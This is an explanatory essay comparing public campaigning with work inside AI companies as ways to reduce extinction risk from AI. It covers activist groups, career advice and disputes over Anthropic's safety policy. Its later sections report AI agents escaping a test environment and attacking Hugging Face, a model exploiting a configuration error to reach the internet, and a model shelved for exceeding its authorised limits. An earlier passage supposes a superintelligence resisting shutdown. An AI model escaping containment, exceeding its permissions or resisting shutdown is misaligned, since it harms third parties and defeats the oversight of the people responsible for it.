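# Public pressure or work inside AI companies: two strategies for reducing the risk of extinction from AI

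## What do "inside game" and "outside game" mean?

Inside game and outside game are two strategies for changing what an institution does. People playing the inside game work within the institution or cooperate with it in private, for example by taking a job there, advising its leaders or testing its products with its permission. People playing the outside game put public pressure on it through protests, open letters, advertising or the press. Political scientists and organisers used both ideas for decades before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). In the AI case, the institutions are governments and AI companies, meaning the firms that build the most capable general AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The people trying to change them think advanced AI could kill everyone.

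Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans, usually because people lose control of it. AI companies train their systems on huge amounts of data instead of writing out the rules by hand, and nobody can yet reliably check what goals a system has acquired in training. This is tolerable while systems are weak, because people can correct them or switch them off. Some researchers expect this to stop working with superintelligence, AI that is better than humans at every kind of thinking. A superintelligent system whose goals conflicted with human ones would have a reason to prevent people from shutting it down, and it might be able to. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. His estimate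 is a personal judgement, since nobody has a way to measure the probability, and other researchers put it close to zero.

An AI company that shares the fear could stop, but its competitors might not. According to enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*, a former software engineer at a San Francisco protest in November 2026 told reporters that OpenAI takes the lead if only Anthropic slows down, and China does if only the United States slows down. Governments are better placed to slow them all down, since a law binds every company in a country and a treaty can bind several countries. But governments disagree about whether to use that power. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to sign an agreement on controlling AI in 2027, while Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international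 guardrails.

### Where the distinction comes from

The political scientist Wyn Grant was writing about "insider groups" and "outsider groups" in British politics by 1978. Isa, in *On the Outside Looking In*, traces the American terms to a 1991 book on interest groups, which used "inside" strategy for lobbying and "outside" strategy for shaping and mobilising public opinion. Before Kollman's *Outside Lobbying* (1998), scholars mostly argued that groups able to talk to Congress directly also appealed to the public to bring in new members. Kollman drew on more than ninety interviews and gave more weight to group leaders' need to show politicians that their position has popular support.

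Weiler and Brändli (2015), in *Inside vs. Outside Lobbying*, define the two strategies by audience. A group lobbies inside when it addresses parties and the government, and outside when it addresses the media and the public. Private meetings give politicians expert information they have no time to gather, while media campaigns and protests put pressure on them. Most groups do some of each. Groups that speak for a broad cause rely more on outside lobbying than industry groups or unions do, partly because officials are slower to give them access and partly because they need publicity to keep their members. Weiler and Brändli compared Swiss and German groups and found that the Swiss cause groups used a more even mix. They attribute this to Switzerland's frequent referendums, which oblige officials to listen to anyone who might win a public vote. If they are right, a group's choice between the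 inside and outside game depends on its access to officials as well as its convictions.

Organisers on the American left also adopted the terms. Jesse Jackson ran for president in 1984 and 1988, and some of his supporters hoped that his Rainbow Coalition would go on to press the Democratic Party from both inside and outside. More recently, Engler and Engler's *It's going to take multiple strategies to win under Trump 2.0* defines the inside game as lobbying, running for office, filing lawsuits and otherwise working through a society's dominant institutions. The Englers count mass protest and building durable membership organisations, such as unions, as ways to press those institutions from outside. They add two more approaches, founding alternative institutions and changing individual lives, which mostly leave the dominant institutions alone. Their definition differs from the political scientists'.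 A bank that buys newspaper advertisements against a new tax is lobbying outside by Weiler and Brändli's measure, but the Englers would hardly count it as building power outside the dominant institutions.

The idea then spread to animal advocacy. Kankyoku (2023), in *A new framing to replace "Welfarism vs. Abolitionism"*, takes the phrase "inside-outside strategy" from the Englers' work and uses it to explain a feud between two groups. The Humane League pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, while Direct Action Everywhere disrupted restaurants and demanded an end to animal farming. Each group thought the other was wasting its time, although members of both shared the same long-term goal. Kankyoku argues that the groups' demands differed because their roles did. Insiders lose access if they make radical demands, and outsiders get no attention if they make modest ones.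 The essay doesn't test this model, and its example of the two approaches working together is an invented campaign in Los Angeles. It also uses the labels loosely. Kankyoku counts the Humane League's corporate campaigns as inside game, but they are outside game by the definition at the start of this section, because a corporate campaign puts public pressure on a named company to adopt a specific measure.

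Holly Elmore, who had worked in animal advocacy, applied the distinction to AI in 2023. She placed that movement's tactics on a spectrum from inside to outside, then made a matching spectrum for AI. Animal advocates were spread fairly evenly across theirs, while people worried about AI were clustered at one end.

### Why work on AI risk began on the inside

Part of the reason was the Overton window, the range of ideas that are politically acceptable to discuss. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, human extinction by AI was well outside it, and a politician who raised the subject risked ridicule. Public campaigners had little support to build on, but a researcher could still join an AI company or talk privately to an official without waiting for public opinion to change.

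Temperament and training mattered too. Many of the people who took the risk seriously had technical skills that AI companies wanted and no experience of campaigning. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Elmore as saying that people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, concluded in 2025 that most AI advocacy had been expert-driven, slow and cut off from public energy.

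Several organisations now work at the other end:

- PauseAI campaigns for an AI pause, a halt to the development of more capable systems. Elmore founded its US branch, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes, and Joseph Miller leads the British one.
- Stop AI is a separate group that campaigns against superintelligence.
- Stop The AI Race, founded by Michaël Trazzi, announced rallies in about 20 cities for November 2026 to demand a treaty between the United States and China.
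- ControlAI, a non-profit with campaigns in Britain and the United States, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence.
- The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did technical research for most of its history. Its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, have since written a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in May 2026 the institute proposed a draft agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

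### From the payroll to the blocked road

Many roles fall between the inside and outside game. Safety researchers employed by AI companies, like Hubinger, are the furthest inside. They can study unreleased models and argue with the people who decide what to release. Outside evaluators are one step further out, because they test a company's models without working for it. They include METR, a Californian non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that recruited technical staff from AI companies. Both need the companies' cooperation to see a model before its release.

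People who advise governments deal with officials in private. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, estimates that 70% of its work consists of confidential memos and letters, each meant for a single policymaker. Briefing legislators is similar but involves more people, since a parliament has hundreds of members, while a government's AI policy may depend on three or four advisers.

Open letters make the argument in public. According to Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a letter of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence and had signatories ranging from Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Advertising, such as billboards and sponsored videos, takes the same message to voters who weren't looking for it. *Lobbying, inside and out*, a theoretical paper on interest groups, counts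 advertising to voters as outside lobbying, alongside grassroots mobilisation.

A legal march takes more people. In February 2026 more than 300 walked from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds marched in London again in late November, this time in a protest organised by PauseAI UK. One person can hold a hunger strike alone, as Trazzi did for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. A small, brief PauseAI protest had convinced him that a single day of protest puts no pressure on a company.

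Civil disobedience is the most confrontational form of outside game. Activists break a law openly and without violence, often expecting arrest. Transformer's example is Insulate Britain, a climate group that blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. Most AI activist groups have avoided such tactics, and PauseAI forbids its members any illegal activity. Both PauseAI and Stop AI condemn violence.

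Decision-makers have different reasons to respond to inside and outside tactics. Researchers and advisers offer skills or information the institution wants. Marchers and hunger strikers don't, so they rely on making it embarrassing for the institution to stay silent.

### Distinctions that people run together

A single line from inside to outside is a simplification because it combines at least four contrasts, which CeSIA's co-founder separated in 2026. People can be insiders or outsiders. Their work can be invisible or visible, and it can target the executive (ministers, officials and their advisers) or the legislature. It can also be operational, such as getting a sentence into an official document, or intellectual, such as writing research papers. People confuse these contrasts because they tend to go together. The typical insider does practical work, out of sight, for someone in a ministry.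 But there are exceptions, such as the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act and is a government institution that does part of its work in public.

The best people to lobby also depend on the country. A British prime minister comes from Parliament and depends on it, so campaigners there have good reason to court ordinary MPs. In France, where the president dominates and the main AI law comes from the EU, CeSIA prefers to approach ministerial advisers.

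A separate distinction, between moderate and radical aims, started the quarrel among animal advocates. In AI, as in animal advocacy, people with either kind of aim may use either method. An employee of an AI company may privately want a worldwide ban, and a protester outside may want only stricter testing.

ControlAI's campaign in Britain falls on both sides of nearly all these distinctions. Its aim is radical, but it began with private briefings, in which a team of three persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly (*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*). The group then drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, which it defined as AI able to do serious damage to national security by getting round the human authorities responsible for it. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026 (Mondaq, *Will The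 UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argued for a ban the same month in an article on the radio station LBC's website.

The briefings and the drafting were inside game. Miotti's article was outside game, and so, more or less, was the lawmakers' appeal, though its signatories sit in Parliament. The bill was partly both, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law and MPs often use them to put pressure on ministers. Employees of AI companies who sign a public letter, as some did in July 2026, have inside jobs but are using an outside method. The labels therefore fit single activities better than they fit people or organisations.

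How much ControlAI achieved depends on its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its work. Sobel's bill came weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the 70 would probably have called for action after that summer even without a briefing, though others may have understood the news only because they had been briefed. Almost every claim of success on either side is hard to assess for the same reason.

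Another problem with counting supporters is that it doesn't measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. A voter can tell a pollster that AI development should stop and then choose a candidate based on taxes or hospitals. Ministers who expect this can refuse a popular proposal with little political risk.

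## How could working at an AI company lower the risk?

People who take jobs at AI companies to reduce the risk hope to change how the company builds models, which ones it releases and what it tells governments. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, sets out the case for and against in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024). It concludes that "it's complicated", because such a job could be the most useful one open to some readers but could also do serious harm.

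The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is also uneasy about his decision to join Anthropic, which he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He had spent almost seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. He thinks the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that a wiser world would forbid all of these companies to build superintelligence. He joined anyway because he thinks AI companies are unusually well placed to do some useful things, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them.

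### Research and rules inside the company

The most direct way is to do safety research, which includes learning how to check what goals a model has acquired and how to give it better ones. AI companies have the strongest models, the computing power for large experiments and the people who built the systems. Researchers elsewhere often have to work with weaker models. If dangerous behaviour appears first in the most capable systems, company staff will be able to study it first.

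But access lowers the risk only if methods that work on today's models also work on more capable ones, and if the company uses them even when they delay a product. The company also has to give its researchers the resources they need. In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling superintelligent AI, left and complained of a lack of support. According to 80,000 Hours, the team reportedly never got the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that the company had publicly promised it.

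Carlsmith's job is to help write the document that describes how Claude, Anthropic's model, should behave. The main objection, which he raises himself, is that an AI that kills everyone will probably be disobeying its instructions, so better instructions wouldn't stop it. He gives this some weight, but he thinks a model could also do great harm by faithfully following a badly written document. The document may affect other dangers too, such as people using AI to seize power. Still, most of the value of his work depends on whether Anthropic can train its models to follow the document at least roughly.

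Other staff write and enforce safety frameworks, which are published rules on the safeguards a company must have before it trains or releases more dangerous models. They choose the danger thresholds, design the tests and check that the safeguards exist. A framework reduces risk only if the tests catch a dangerous ability in time and someone can enforce the rules even when doing so costs the company money.

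The company can also rewrite the rules. Critics complained that Anthropic trained a more dangerous class of model before it had defined certain warning-sign tests, and that it narrowed a security requirement to leave out employees with access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Carlsmith hadn't looked into these complaints in detail and thought Anthropic's choices might have been reasonable, but he still saw them as a reason not to rely on voluntary rules, especially as competition gets fiercer.

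### Changing what rivals and governments do

Even if one company made its own models perfectly safe, a rival's model could still cause extinction. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, described several ways a company can influence the rest of the industry. It can develop a safety measure and make it cheap and practical enough that rivals have little excuse not to adopt it. It can also earn a reputation for responsibility that helps it hire, which pushes rivals to compete on safety too.

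Safety frameworks may have spread from one AI company to others. Anthropic published one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year. 80,000 Hours says only that Anthropic's framework "seems to have influenced" the others. Those companies faced the same questions and might have written something similar anyway.

Rivals have much less reason to copy a safety measure that would lose them a lot of speed or money, which limits what can spread. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, summarises Karnofsky's view as accepting a very small "safety tax", meaning a small loss of speed or money, for a large gain in safety. An AI pause would impose about the largest safety tax of any measure. Karnofsky accepts this limit on what can spread because his goal is to make the situation better, even if it doesn't become good. If measures with a small safety tax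 would leave most of the danger in place, getting rivals to copy them can't achieve much.

The company also has to keep its models close to the best available, since rivals won't feel much pressure from a firm with outdated ones. A few years ago Karnofsky wasn't sure that any company could compete at that level and still put safety first. He now thinks Anthropic does both, though he says this may not last. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and told Wiblin that he isn't a neutral party.

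A company can also warn the outside world, whatever its rivals do. It can publish how its unreleased models behave in tests and how customers use the released ones, which gives governments evidence they couldn't collect themselves. But it has to be willing to publish results that embarrass it, and people have to believe the warning isn't marketing. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should choose carefully when to raise the alarm, because its credibility as an industry leader is worth conserving. That's sensible advice, although a company could use it to justify staying quiet for years.

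Finally, people inside AI companies can influence others through lobbying. Officials listen to the companies because the companies understand the technology, and 80,000 Hours had the impression that they were instrumental in the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Lobbying reduces the risk only if a company asks for rules that would restrain it. Remmelt Ellen, who opposes taking these jobs, argues in the discussion under his post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) that AI companies lobby like other technology firms, to open markets, postpone restrictions and burden smaller competitors with paperwork. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges the conflict of interest. Carlsmith says he might have pushed harder for regulation than Anthropic did.

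### Being there at a critical moment

One decision could matter more than years of ordinary work. If a company found evidence that its newest model was dangerous and had a few days to decide whether to continue, staff who understood the evidence could argue for a delay. If they lost the argument, they could resign or go to a regulator. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the race on its own at some point, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

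This only works if the danger becomes visible before it's too late and the worried employees find out about it. A commenter on Ellen's post argued that engineers who make models more capable might be better placed than safety staff, because they may see more of what the company is building and managers can't dismiss their concerns as a safety team doing its job. The commenter expected whistleblowers to come forward once the danger was close. Ellen thought that by then the companies would have too much money and political power for anyone to restrain them, so he urged staff to expose present harms instead, such as the use of illegally obtained data.

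Worried employees also need enough colleagues on their side. In late 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing him of dishonesty. The staff had enough leverage to bring him back by threatening to leave, and he then replaced the board. 80,000 Hours advises people not to take a job mainly to change a company's culture or decisions.

80,000 Hours' newer advice, *What should you do next?*, puts more emphasis on employees' leverage. It tells company staff that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon", which could happen if AI systems take over the research that makes those employees hard to replace. Two of its three examples from OpenAI are people who left: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. Much of the value of their jobs at OpenAI came from the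 skills, contacts and credentials they took with them.

### Does the work speed up dangerous AI?

Most jobs at AI companies help build more powerful AI sooner, which leaves everyone less time to make it safe. 80,000 Hours says this is true of sales, fundraising and human resources as well as engineering, and tells readers to avoid such roles unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and always answers "No" to engineers who ask whether to join, on the grounds that the companies' main output hastens superhuman AI and no company is on track to make it safe.

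Safety research can also speed up AI development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Many researchers regard this as a safety technique because it makes models easier to control, but it also made them more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. Ellen thinks the problem is general. Tools for inspecting and correcting a model help a company turn it into a product, and research on a dangerous ability can give others the idea of building it. Managers can also move safety staff to other work.

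80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of safety research still reduces risk on balance, but it admits that experts disagree about which research does. It also offers two reasons why acceleration might not be so bad:

- **Chips:** If research slows while chip production continues, much more computing power will be available later, and progress could then come in a sudden jump. Ellen replies that AI companies' own orders drive chip production, so slower companies would also mean fewer chips. 80,000 Hours itself says Altman's large investments in computing undermine this argument when it comes from OpenAI.
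- **A careful leader:** If somebody is going to build dangerous AI anyway, it may be better for the most careful company to get there first. Karnofsky rejects the idea that all the companies would like to slow down and are only trapped by competition. He thinks some of them don't believe in the risk and would be glad to see Anthropic go.

The problem with the second argument, as Ellen points out, is that staff at every AI company can use it. Carlsmith uses a version of it when he says he feels worse about a world without Anthropic. He adds that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's employees would do instead.

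Carlsmith doesn't think the decision to join depends on whether the company does more good than harm. By default, an employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, but a particular job can still have the opposite effect. For example, 80,000 Hours thinks protecting a model's weights from theft is useful however irresponsible the company is. The objection that employees speed up AI development is therefore weak for a few jobs like this one, though strong for most. Safety research is in between, because nobody can say how much a given result speeds up development or how much danger it removes.

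Some critics would prefer that people who are worried about AI campaign for a halt from outside the companies, because they expect companies to resist restraints. Carlsmith supports a halt but thinks it would mostly provide more time for safety research, which people would still have to do. He also thinks insiders can help bring about a halt by publishing evidence of danger.

### Would someone else have taken the job?

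If a company will fill a job regardless, an employee's effect is only the difference between what they do and what the next candidate would have done. Some people use this to defend taking harmful jobs, arguing that the harm would happen anyway.

80,000 Hours thinks "someone else would do the job anyway" is a weak defence. The person who gets the offer will probably do the work better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talent, so one more willing candidate means more work gets done. An anonymous adviser it quotes argues that one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth to progress, while the experience could make that person much more useful to safety later. The adviser bases this fraction on the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. 80,000 Hours sees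 some merit in this argument but warns that people can use such reasoning to justify unethical acts. Even a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe may also be large.

The opposite argument applies to safety jobs. A commenter told Ellen that if worried people turn these jobs down, the company will hire someone less skilled and less concerned about safety. Ellen answered that people shouldn't treat the choice as an individual one. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations all stopped recommending AI companies, a whole community would learn that the companies had broken their side of the bargain. He would rather the companies had to hire less talented people who looked less trustworthy. Such a boycott might work, but a single applicant can't organise one by declining an offer.

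The argument about how easily a worker could be replaced applies to the harm they do as well as the good. If a safety researcher is hard to replace, any acceleration of AI development they cause would also be less likely to happen without them.

### Pay, friends and respectability

People who depend on an institution can drift toward its interests and views, which is called capture. This can happen even to people doing useful work at an AI company, and it has several possible causes. Pay is high and often rewards people for staying, so some don't leave when they think they should. Many employees also own shares, which could lose value if the company slowed down. Carlsmith notes that someone with influence over safety decisions can directly affect the shares' value.

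Carlsmith says he'll arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave Anthropic and to see its shares fall. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one commenter wanted him to refuse shares altogether. The discussion also included the argument that a warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's financial interest, although having no conflict at all is probably better with the general public.

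Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that employees may come to take the risk less seriously simply because their colleagues do. 80,000 Hours advises staff to keep friends outside the company, save money and be ready to quit. In May 2026, its co-founder Benjamin Todd was still stressing peer effects and the need to keep questioning one's motives, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*. Carlsmith had published his main views before he joined and plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with him. But he won't promise never to move toward his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. These precautions are reasonable, but they rely on people noticing changes in their own judgement.

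Employees may also be less free to speak. Until May 2024 OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and Anthropic also once had secret agreements of this kind. Carlsmith negotiated his terms in advance and needs approval only for writing about his work at Anthropic, though he also expects informal pressure.

Safety staff can make a company look responsible, whatever they say. Ellen uses the term "safetywashing" for safety work or language that does this without reducing the danger. He says it helps AI companies recruit idealistic researchers, win over politicians and attract customers. Carlsmith published his disagreements with Anthropic partly so that nobody would mistake his joining the company for full approval. He admits that some people will anyway. Most employees don't publish a long list of reservations when they take a job.

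Organisations that recommend these jobs face the same charge. Ellen complained that 80,000 Hours' job board advertised IT support and product engineering jobs at AI companies as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that even a non-safety role can be the best next step for some people. 80,000 Hours had removed one of the listings Ellen objected to, and it discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky co-founded. That doesn't make its advice wrong, but it shows how closely advisers, funders and companies are connected.

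### Whose judgement is more distorted?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, thinks campaigning also harms people's judgement. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (August 2025), he compares "moderates", who try to get AI companies to adopt cheap safety measures, with "radicals", who want costly restrictions such as an AI pause. He agrees that moderates become too friendly to the companies. But they spend their time persuading company staff who know the subject well, notice bluffing and attack weak arguments. Moderates also make specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and pay less attention. Shlegeris thinks this rewards slogans and confidence over accuracy, and has made many radicals sloppy.

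His evidence is his own experience, and he doesn't claim that moderates have the better strategy overall. He also works outside the companies and says that working inside one carries "substantial risks" to a person's judgement. His essay therefore supports arguing with company staff much more than joining them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that moderates choose beliefs that sound reasonable to their friends. He gave two examples from Open Philanthropy: a forecast that put the median date for human-level AI at 2050, and a report in which Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Other commenters corrected some of these details, and Yudkowsky accepted a correction about Carlsmith's report. They also pointed out that the forecast gave roughly a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Shlegeris answered that his own argument didn't apply to the forecast, because almost nobody was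 pressing companies for specific safety changes when it came out in 2020. Another commenter distinguished moderate beliefs from the moderate methods that Shlegeris was defending.

Yudkowsky's examples therefore don't refute the essay, but they show that well-informed people can share a mistake. Carlsmith's own estimate of the danger has since risen.

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, raised the more damaging objection that big changes inside companies depend much more on building coalitions than on technical knowledge. Staff can settle a choice between two training runs by technical argument, but replacing a chief executive takes allies and broad intuitions. If he's right, moderates think more clearly partly because they ask for less, and an insider who wanted a major change would face many of the same temptations as a campaigner. Another reply compared the essay to looking for lost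 keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Having expert critics doesn't make a line of work the best way to reduce the risk from AI, since physicists have them too.

Another objection was that the feedback moderates get reflects how company staff see the world. Over time, moderates may stop questioning what the staff take for granted, including that the company should keep building more powerful models.

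A narrower version of Shlegeris's argument still holds. Informed critics probably help moderates understand how models work, what a safety measure costs and why a company might reject it. They're much less help on whether the company should be building superintelligence at all, because many of them have careers that depend on the answer. Campaigners can get some of the same benefit without giving up their aims. One commenter imagined a PauseAI donor who still cares what well-informed supporters of Anthropic's strategy think and tries to understand their case as they would put it themselves.

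## What have safety-minded staff changed at AI companies?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have for years employed people who worry about extinction, so the arguments for joining these companies can now be checked against what such staff have achieved. Staff have fairly often won published rules and more access for outside evaluators, but rarely anything that would let a competitor overtake their company. The main exceptions came in the summer and autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's own systems had broken out of a test environment, and it's hard to tell how much they were due to staff and how much to alarm over the incident.

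### The record up to 2024

The spread of safety frameworks is the insiders' best-known success. In a review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its September 2023 framework encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs, and that some companies later built filters like its own to block requests for help with biological weapons. But the British government also asked AI companies to publish their safety policies ahead of a summit it hosted in November 2023, so the later frameworks may owe as much to government pressure as to Anthropic's example. Adopting a framework also required little of companies at first. Each company chose its own danger thresholds, and Anthropic didn't switch on its stricter safeguards until May 2025.

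Transformer lists computing power for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) among the things safety staff have successfully argued for inside AI companies. But OpenAI reportedly never delivered the fifth of its computing power that it promised its superalignment team in July 2023, an expensive commitment, and it had dissolved the team by June 2024. Demand from ChatGPT's users may explain the failure to deliver just as well as indifference to safety does, since ChatGPT and alignment research needed the same chips.

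The most drastic attempt to change an AI company from within was the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023. The directors' complaint was about his honesty, not safety, so the episode is an imperfect test of working inside companies. But his return within five days showed that formal authority gives a board little power on its own. The board could legally dismiss him, but it couldn't run OpenAI without the employees who were threatening to leave.

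Staff had more success against OpenAI's exit agreements, which lasted until a public outcry in May 2024, as 80,000 Hours notes. The agreements had forbidden departing employees to criticize the company or reveal that the agreements existed. People who had left or were leaving supplied the information that led to the outcry. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation when they warn about serious risks. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they complained that broad confidentiality agreements still stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. Two years later, OpenAI's staff were again arguing about retaliation.

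### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, which could have cost the company a great deal. The policy defined a series of "AI Safety Levels" for increasingly dangerous models, each with its own required safeguards against misuse and theft. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the pledge also covered releasing models.

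Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, in the third version of the policy. It gave three main reasons:

- **Unclear tests:** Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the same tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
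- **Slow governments:** Anthropic had expected to need help with the highest levels. It hoped that by the time it reached them, governments would see the danger and require safeguards of everyone. Instead, American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
- **Cost:** The company had managed the third level alone and at reasonable expense. The higher levels might be impossible for one firm. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

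Competition drove all of this. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some hard commitments with public goals, and the company will grade its own progress toward them. Anthropic also promised to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. By the end of May it had revised the policy three more times.

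The change can reasonably be defended. Anthropic could have kept the pledge on paper and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's intent. By admitting that it won't stop alone, the company at least gives governments accurate information. Still, a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before reaching the levels it thought would be hardest to meet. Its explanation doesn't record how safety staff divided over the decision, but some may well have supported it, which would mean that even people who worry about extinction concluded that their company couldn't keep the pledge.

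### After the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) took part in the attack. Staff who warned about losing control of AI had previously relied mostly on theory and experiments, but could now cite an attack on a real company that nobody had told the models to carry out.

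On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Mowshowitz called it the most important letter in years.

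So many senior signatures made it easier for junior staff to say the same thing, and for officials to take it seriously. But the signatories asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible if it became necessary, not for their employers to slow down, and neither company gave anything up by endorsing the letter. The letter appeared less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so nobody can say how many people would have signed it at another time.

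On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused training on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said the pause lasted two weeks and applied to the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company dated the incident to 20 September and resumed training on 1 October, so the pause lasted eleven days at most. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI blocked internet access during the pause and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown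 flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

These pauses are the best evidence that an AI company will sometimes stop work when stopping is expensive, but they are weaker evidence that staff can make it stop. A company whose systems break into other companies has reasons to suspend work even without pressure from staff, including lawsuits and frightened customers. Altman also described the spending on safety as a way to go faster later, telling reporters it would "allow us to continue to progress model capability a lot".

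Safety staff still mattered in working out what the agents had done. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who monitored OpenAI's models, helped investigate the attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR. A company without such people might have treated the attack as an ordinary security failure, fixed the vulnerability and continued training.

In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is close to the outcome insiders hope for, in which a company's own tests find a problem and the company holds the model back. However, a model that ignores its limits is also a bad product, and a third public incident in three months would have been very damaging. The decision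 shows that internal tests can stop a release when stopping it also serves the company's commercial interest.

### Three dismissals

By 1 October OpenAI had fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports that the company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust, and that a research executive told staff OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. The three disagreed publicly a week later. Korbak said managers had told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR, but had given him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its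 agents' reasoning. Balesni said managers had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

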